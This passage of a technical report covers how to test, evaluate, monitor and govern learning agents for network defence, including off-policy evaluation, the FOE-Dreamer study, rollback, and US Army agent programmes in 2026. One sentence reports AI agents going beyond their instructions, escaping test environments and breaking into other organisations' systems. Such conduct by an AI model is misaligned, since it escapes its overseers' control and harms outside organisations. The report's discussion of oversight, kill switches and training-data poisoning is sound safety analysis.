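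Silent running tests the agent on current data. A few days of this would have revealed that the false-alert rate Nyberg and colleagues used in training was too low. Real intrusions are rare, so the organisation also has to stage some attacks, or the test will measure only the agent's needless actions. Only the operators' decisions are carried out on the network, so after the first disagreement the agent is responding to a situation that its own actions might have prevented.

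Only the third stage shows what the agent's actions do. The organisation can assign similar machines at random to the agent and to the existing playbook, so that it doesn't credit the agent for a quiet month. Restorations need a separate trial because they can destroy evidence, and the agent's success with reversible actions is a poor guide to how well it will restore machines.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

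*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy, the *logging policy*, to estimate how well a new policy, the *target policy*, would perform. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) recommends it where testing the new policy would be impractical or unethical.

The basic method gives more weight to past episodes that the target policy would have been likely to produce. An episode's weight is

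w = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π is the target policy, μ is the logging policy, aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything known before that action, and Π denotes the product of the ratios over all steps. The estimate is the average of w times the return.

Suppose analysts restored the server after 80% of doubtful alerts and waited after the other 20%, and the target policy always waits. With one doubtful alert per episode, each episode in which the analysts waited gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the rest get zero. With five such alerts, the analysts waited every time in only one episode in 3,125. That episode gets a weight of 3,125, so the estimate depends on a handful of episodes. If the analysts always restored the server, the records contain no information about waiting, and this method gives no estimate.

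*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) measured this effect by mixing data from the target policy with data from a very different policy. Most methods became less accurate as the target policy's share of the data fell.

Resets cause a worse problem, because they erase the information the estimate needs. Jajoo (2026) proved this with a simple game in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*. An agent walks down one of two corridors that look identical, and the corridor it ends in determines its chance of a reward. At each step it can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The evaluator doesn't know which corridor an agent enters if it continues at the first step. The target policy always continues, so its value depends entirely on which corridor that is.

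A gate has the same effect as restoring a server. The agent's position is known afterwards, but nobody can find out where it would otherwise have ended up. Only episodes without a single gate are informative, and with H steps their share is

(1/3) × (2/3)^(H − 2)

The evaluator needs 43 recorded episodes for a 90% chance of a correct answer when H is 4, and 143,982 when H is 24. At 30 seconds per step, a 24-step episode takes 12 minutes, so the records would have to cover more than three years of continuous operation. The data would pass the usual checks because the logging policy chose every action at least one time in six.

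Jajoo designed the game as a worst case, and most networks reveal more information during an episode. Even in this game, seven episodes of any length are enough if the evaluator can run the target policy. A short, supervised trial can therefore be more useful than a large archive, which is a good reason for the limited-action stage.

Records can also be misleading when analysts knew something the log omits. Suppose administrators cause half of a certain kind of alert and intruders cause the other half. Analysts can phone the administrators to check, so they wait after 90% of the harmless alerts and only 10% of the hostile ones. Waiting loses 10 points if the alert is hostile and none if it is harmless. In the log, waiting loses an average of 1 point, because only a tenth of the alerts on which analysts waited were hostile. A policy that always waited would lose an average of 5. *PAC Guarantees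 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy called sensitivity analysis. The evaluator assumes a limit on how strongly the missing information could have influenced the decisions, then calculates the range of values consistent with that limit. If the range is wide, the evaluator needs more data.

### When the agent produces its own training data

The same gaps affect training. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely on stored records, without letting it act. This is safe during training, but nothing corrects the policy's mistakes about actions that are rare in the records. Suppose the records show that restoring a server is worth −5, and the neural network's estimate for isolating it, which nobody has tried, is −2. A value-based learner will choose isolation. If isolation is actually worse, trying it in a simulator would lower the estimate, but offline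 the estimate stays at −2. Offline methods therefore usually keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour or lower their estimates for unfamiliar actions, which also limits how much they can improve on the people who produced the records.

Once the agent is in operation, its own decisions determine what it can learn next. For example, a defender that restores a server after every port scan produces a log of scans followed by restorations, with no break-ins. The log would look the same whether every restoration had stopped an intruder or an administrator had run every scan. Retraining on this log therefore can't correct the habit, however much data the defender collects.

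The organisation can reduce the problem by having the agent copy a machine's disk and memory before restoring it, so that an analyst can check whether an intruder was there. It can also add some variety to the agent's actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies this for product recommendation systems. Favouring the actions that seem best makes estimates less noisy but can leave out actions that a later policy might take.

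In network defence, the organisation can safely vary only mild responses. It should not leave a suspected intruder on a payroll server to collect data. The agent could choose more detailed logging instead of a temporary block for 10% of minor alerts and record that probability. After 1,000 minor alerts, it would have about 100 examples of the logging response.

### A frozen policy or continued learning

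A *frozen* policy keeps the same weights until its operators replace it. Its test results still apply as long as the network and the attackers don't change much, and investigators can reproduce its decisions, but the policy becomes outdated.

A policy that keeps learning can follow those changes, but each update produces a policy that nobody has tested. Attackers can also poison the new data, as described earlier. Updates can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common remedies. *Regularisation* restricts changes to what the network has already learned, and *rehearsal* mixes stored experience from old tasks into the new training.

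Neither regularisation nor rehearsal reliably prevents forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tested elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method that limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The agent forgot less but still got worse at those tasks, and adjusting the method's settings didn't help much. Potteiger and colleagues included the old scripted attackers when they retrained KEEP, which is similar to rehearsal, but its losses against them still rose.

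Labels are another difficulty, because a live network doesn't show which alerts were real attacks. One workaround, *pseudo-labelling*, treats the system's own guesses as correct labels. In *Adapting Under Fire* (2025), a learning agent chose how to update an attack detector as the attacks changed. During training, it used pseudo-labelling less and came to favour *online learning*, which updates the detector as new examples arrive, and *active learning*, which obtains correct labels for a few selected examples. This supports keeping people in the process, although the agent's reward didn't account for all the drawbacks of each method.

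For most organisations, the sensible compromise is to freeze the deployed policy and retrain a copy separately. The retrained copy has to pass the tests before it replaces the old version. Continued learning on the live network is easier to justify for components that can't take actions, such as one that estimates the normal alert rate.

### FOE-Dreamer

In November 2026, Du and Kiekintveld described FOE-Dreamer, an attempt to learn on running machines without a simulator. The "operational networks" in the paper's title are copies of the emulated network described earlier, which has public web servers, a database and office workstations. They are not a company's live network.

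Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy defends eight copies of the network for one episode each.
2. The system uses all the stored experience to improve its *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the defender will observe and what reward it will receive.
3. The policy practises inside the world model, where a step takes almost no time and can't harm anything.
4. The system updates the policy from this imagined experience.

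The world model separates what the defender can influence, such as whether a host is isolated, from ordinary user activity. Without this separation, if a user logs in just as the defender isolates a host, the model may attribute alerts caused by the login to the isolation. A third component summarises the attacker's recent behaviour.

FOE-Dreamer roughly halved Rainbow's losses. That advantage is about five or six times its standard error, judging from the spread across five training runs, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The contribution of each component is less certain, because the differences measured by removing them are only 1.3 to 2.3 times their standard errors. Removing the separate treatment of user activity worsened the score by 14 points against the cautious attacker and 10 against the bolder one. Also removing the attacker summary worsened it by another 16 and 10 points.

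The method needs little experience. Three days of training on eight copies allow at most about 3,900 episodes, or 390,000 steps, after allowing for the time to reset the machines, whereas Le and Stadler's simulated plant defender used 5 million steps. But the policy changes after every round of eight episodes, so training could involve more than 400 versions. Du and Kiekintveld call the method deployment-efficient because it needs few interactions with the network, but an organisation that tests each version before letting it act needs a method that produces few versions.

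Training this way on a live network would also require staged attacks, because the attacker summary is learned from a record of the attacker's true actions, and real intruders don't provide one. Both attackers in the study followed fixed scripts, and Du and Kiekintveld didn't test the defender against unfamiliar or adaptive attackers.

The running machines revealed details that simulators often leave out. Rebooting a host took two to six seconds, while isolating it took less than one. The policy learned to choose isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. One route to full control of a host produced no alert until a scheduled task ran, so no policy could have reacted sooner.

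### Monitoring, rollback and revalidation

After release, operators need to notice when the agent no longer suits its network. They can track the number and type of alerts, how often the agent takes each action, how often people reverse its decisions, and how long its actions take to work. Suppose it normally restores four machines a day. If restorations were independent, a day with 12 or more would happen by chance about once in three years. The cause could be a real attack, a faulty sensor or an intruder provoking the agent, so a count that high should lead to an investigation rather than automatic retraining.

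Investigators can explain a decision only if the log records what the agent received, which version of the policy was running, what it proposed, what the network did, and whether a person intervened. For off-policy evaluation, the log must also include the probability of the chosen action. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to keep security logs on a separate system and protect them from tampering. This protection matters more for a learning agent, because altered logs could also corrupt its next round of training.

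*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. Operators have to restore the alert-processing software and thresholds along with the weights, since an old policy may process a new data format incorrectly. Rollback changes only future decisions, so operators still have to reverse the faulty version's earlier actions. The old version may also be vulnerable to the attack that prompted the update, so operators may need to reduce its authority until a better version is ready.

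Every update needs revalidation, including changes to the software around the policy. The two models in the replay study reacted in opposite ways, which suggests that changing the language model behind the same prompt also counts as an update. The team can repeat the test grid, add every past failure to it, and run the new version alongside the old one without carrying out the new version's decisions. If the two disagree on 2% of 2,880 decisions a day, that is about 58 cases, few enough to review. A new version that does better on average may still have lost an ability that the old one had.

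### Automated systems that trigger each other

Testing an agent on its own can miss problems that arise when it runs alongside other automation. Many organisations, for example, use software that replaces a server when it stops responding. If the agent isolates a suspicious server, this software may start a new one. The new server's unfamiliar activity may then trigger another alert, and the agent isolates that server too. This cycle can keep the service offline even though both systems are working as designed.

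The defender's own actions can cause the alerts. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, isolating or rebooting a host makes user activity fail, which produces alerts. Their defender sometimes alternated between the two actions before it had identified which attacker it faced, which disrupted users for no benefit.

A simple calculation shows when such a chain dies out. If each response causes g further responses on average, one initial response leads to a total of

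1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The total is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the chain has no expected end. A small change in g can have a large effect when g is already close to 1, and an attacker who understands the loop needs to trigger it only once.

Designers can lower g by making the agent wait before acting on the same machine again, and by marking alerts that its own actions are likely to cause. The agent still has to check the marked alerts. All automated systems should record their actions in one place, and a separate control should pause them and call a person when a machine changes state several times within a few minutes. Testers can only partly test for loops during silent running, because the agent's recommendations don't change anything at that stage.

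### Military and government practice in 2026

The US Army already uses some AI agents on its network. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, and by August the command had 17 "agentic" teams searching the defence network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said people remained responsible for all risk.

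The Army's process for deploying AI agents resembles a staged release. Agents need a job-qualification approval before they take on supervised missions, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that they work first in an isolated test environment and then on the Army's network, where people check their work, retrain them and gradually loosen their limits. Eubank said that none had strayed so far. The Army hasn't published error rates or the evidence it requires at each step, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the process is.

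Project Griffin is at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the Army asked companies for a system that would automatically isolate hosts or block traffic and create a service ticket for every action, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists further demands, including adjustable confidence thresholds, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and an undo function. An undo function can't reverse some effects, such as a missed deadline or lost evidence.

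These are requirements in a solicitation, not features of a working product. Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. World Wide Technology called its work a prototype.

The Army is also planning agents that attack. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes leaked documents about the ECHOTRIBBLE programme, whose agents would find and "neutralize" targets in an adversary's systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that, according to public records, the tool must work "with minimal human oversight". The organisers chose one bid on 8 October, with a contract still to follow. In their slides, they planned a prototype for about 23 November but also allowed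 six months of work, so the date had probably slipped. An operator can correct a defensive agent on the Army's own network, but an agent on an enemy network that is cut off from the internet may be unable to receive a stop command.

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by escaping test environments and breaking into other organisations' systems.

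On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used language-model agents to automate part of the attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says the agents use familiar techniques and exploit familiar weaknesses, but work faster and reach more targets. That strengthens the case for a fast response, though CISA doesn't call for autonomous defenders. It recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, and naming people who can carry out containment actions that the organisation has approved and tested beforehand.

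Most of this activity appears to involve language models. CISA says so about the attackers, and Project Griffin's officials worry about the cost of tokens, the units of text that language-model companies charge for. Public accounts of Task Force Lexington don't explain how its agents work, and "retraining" there doesn't necessarily mean reinforcement learning. So none of these programmes shows that a small policy trained from scratch in a simulator is ready for a live network.

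### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs and to let people oversee and stop them. For systems that keep learning, developers will also have to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the dates.

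Many network defenders may never be classified as high-risk. Under the Act's introductory text, components used only for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A defender that can reset a water tank's controller is harder to classify because it also affects the physical process. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Operators of essential services already have other duties under national laws that implement the EU's NIS2 directive. They must manage their cybersecurity risks and give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. An outage caused by their own defender could qualify. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers, so a company's agent generally can't pursue an intruder onto another organisation's machines. The legal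 position of autonomous responses by the Army is less settled. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said agents would respond together with a human operator at first and perhaps alone later, and acknowledged that policy and legal questions remained.
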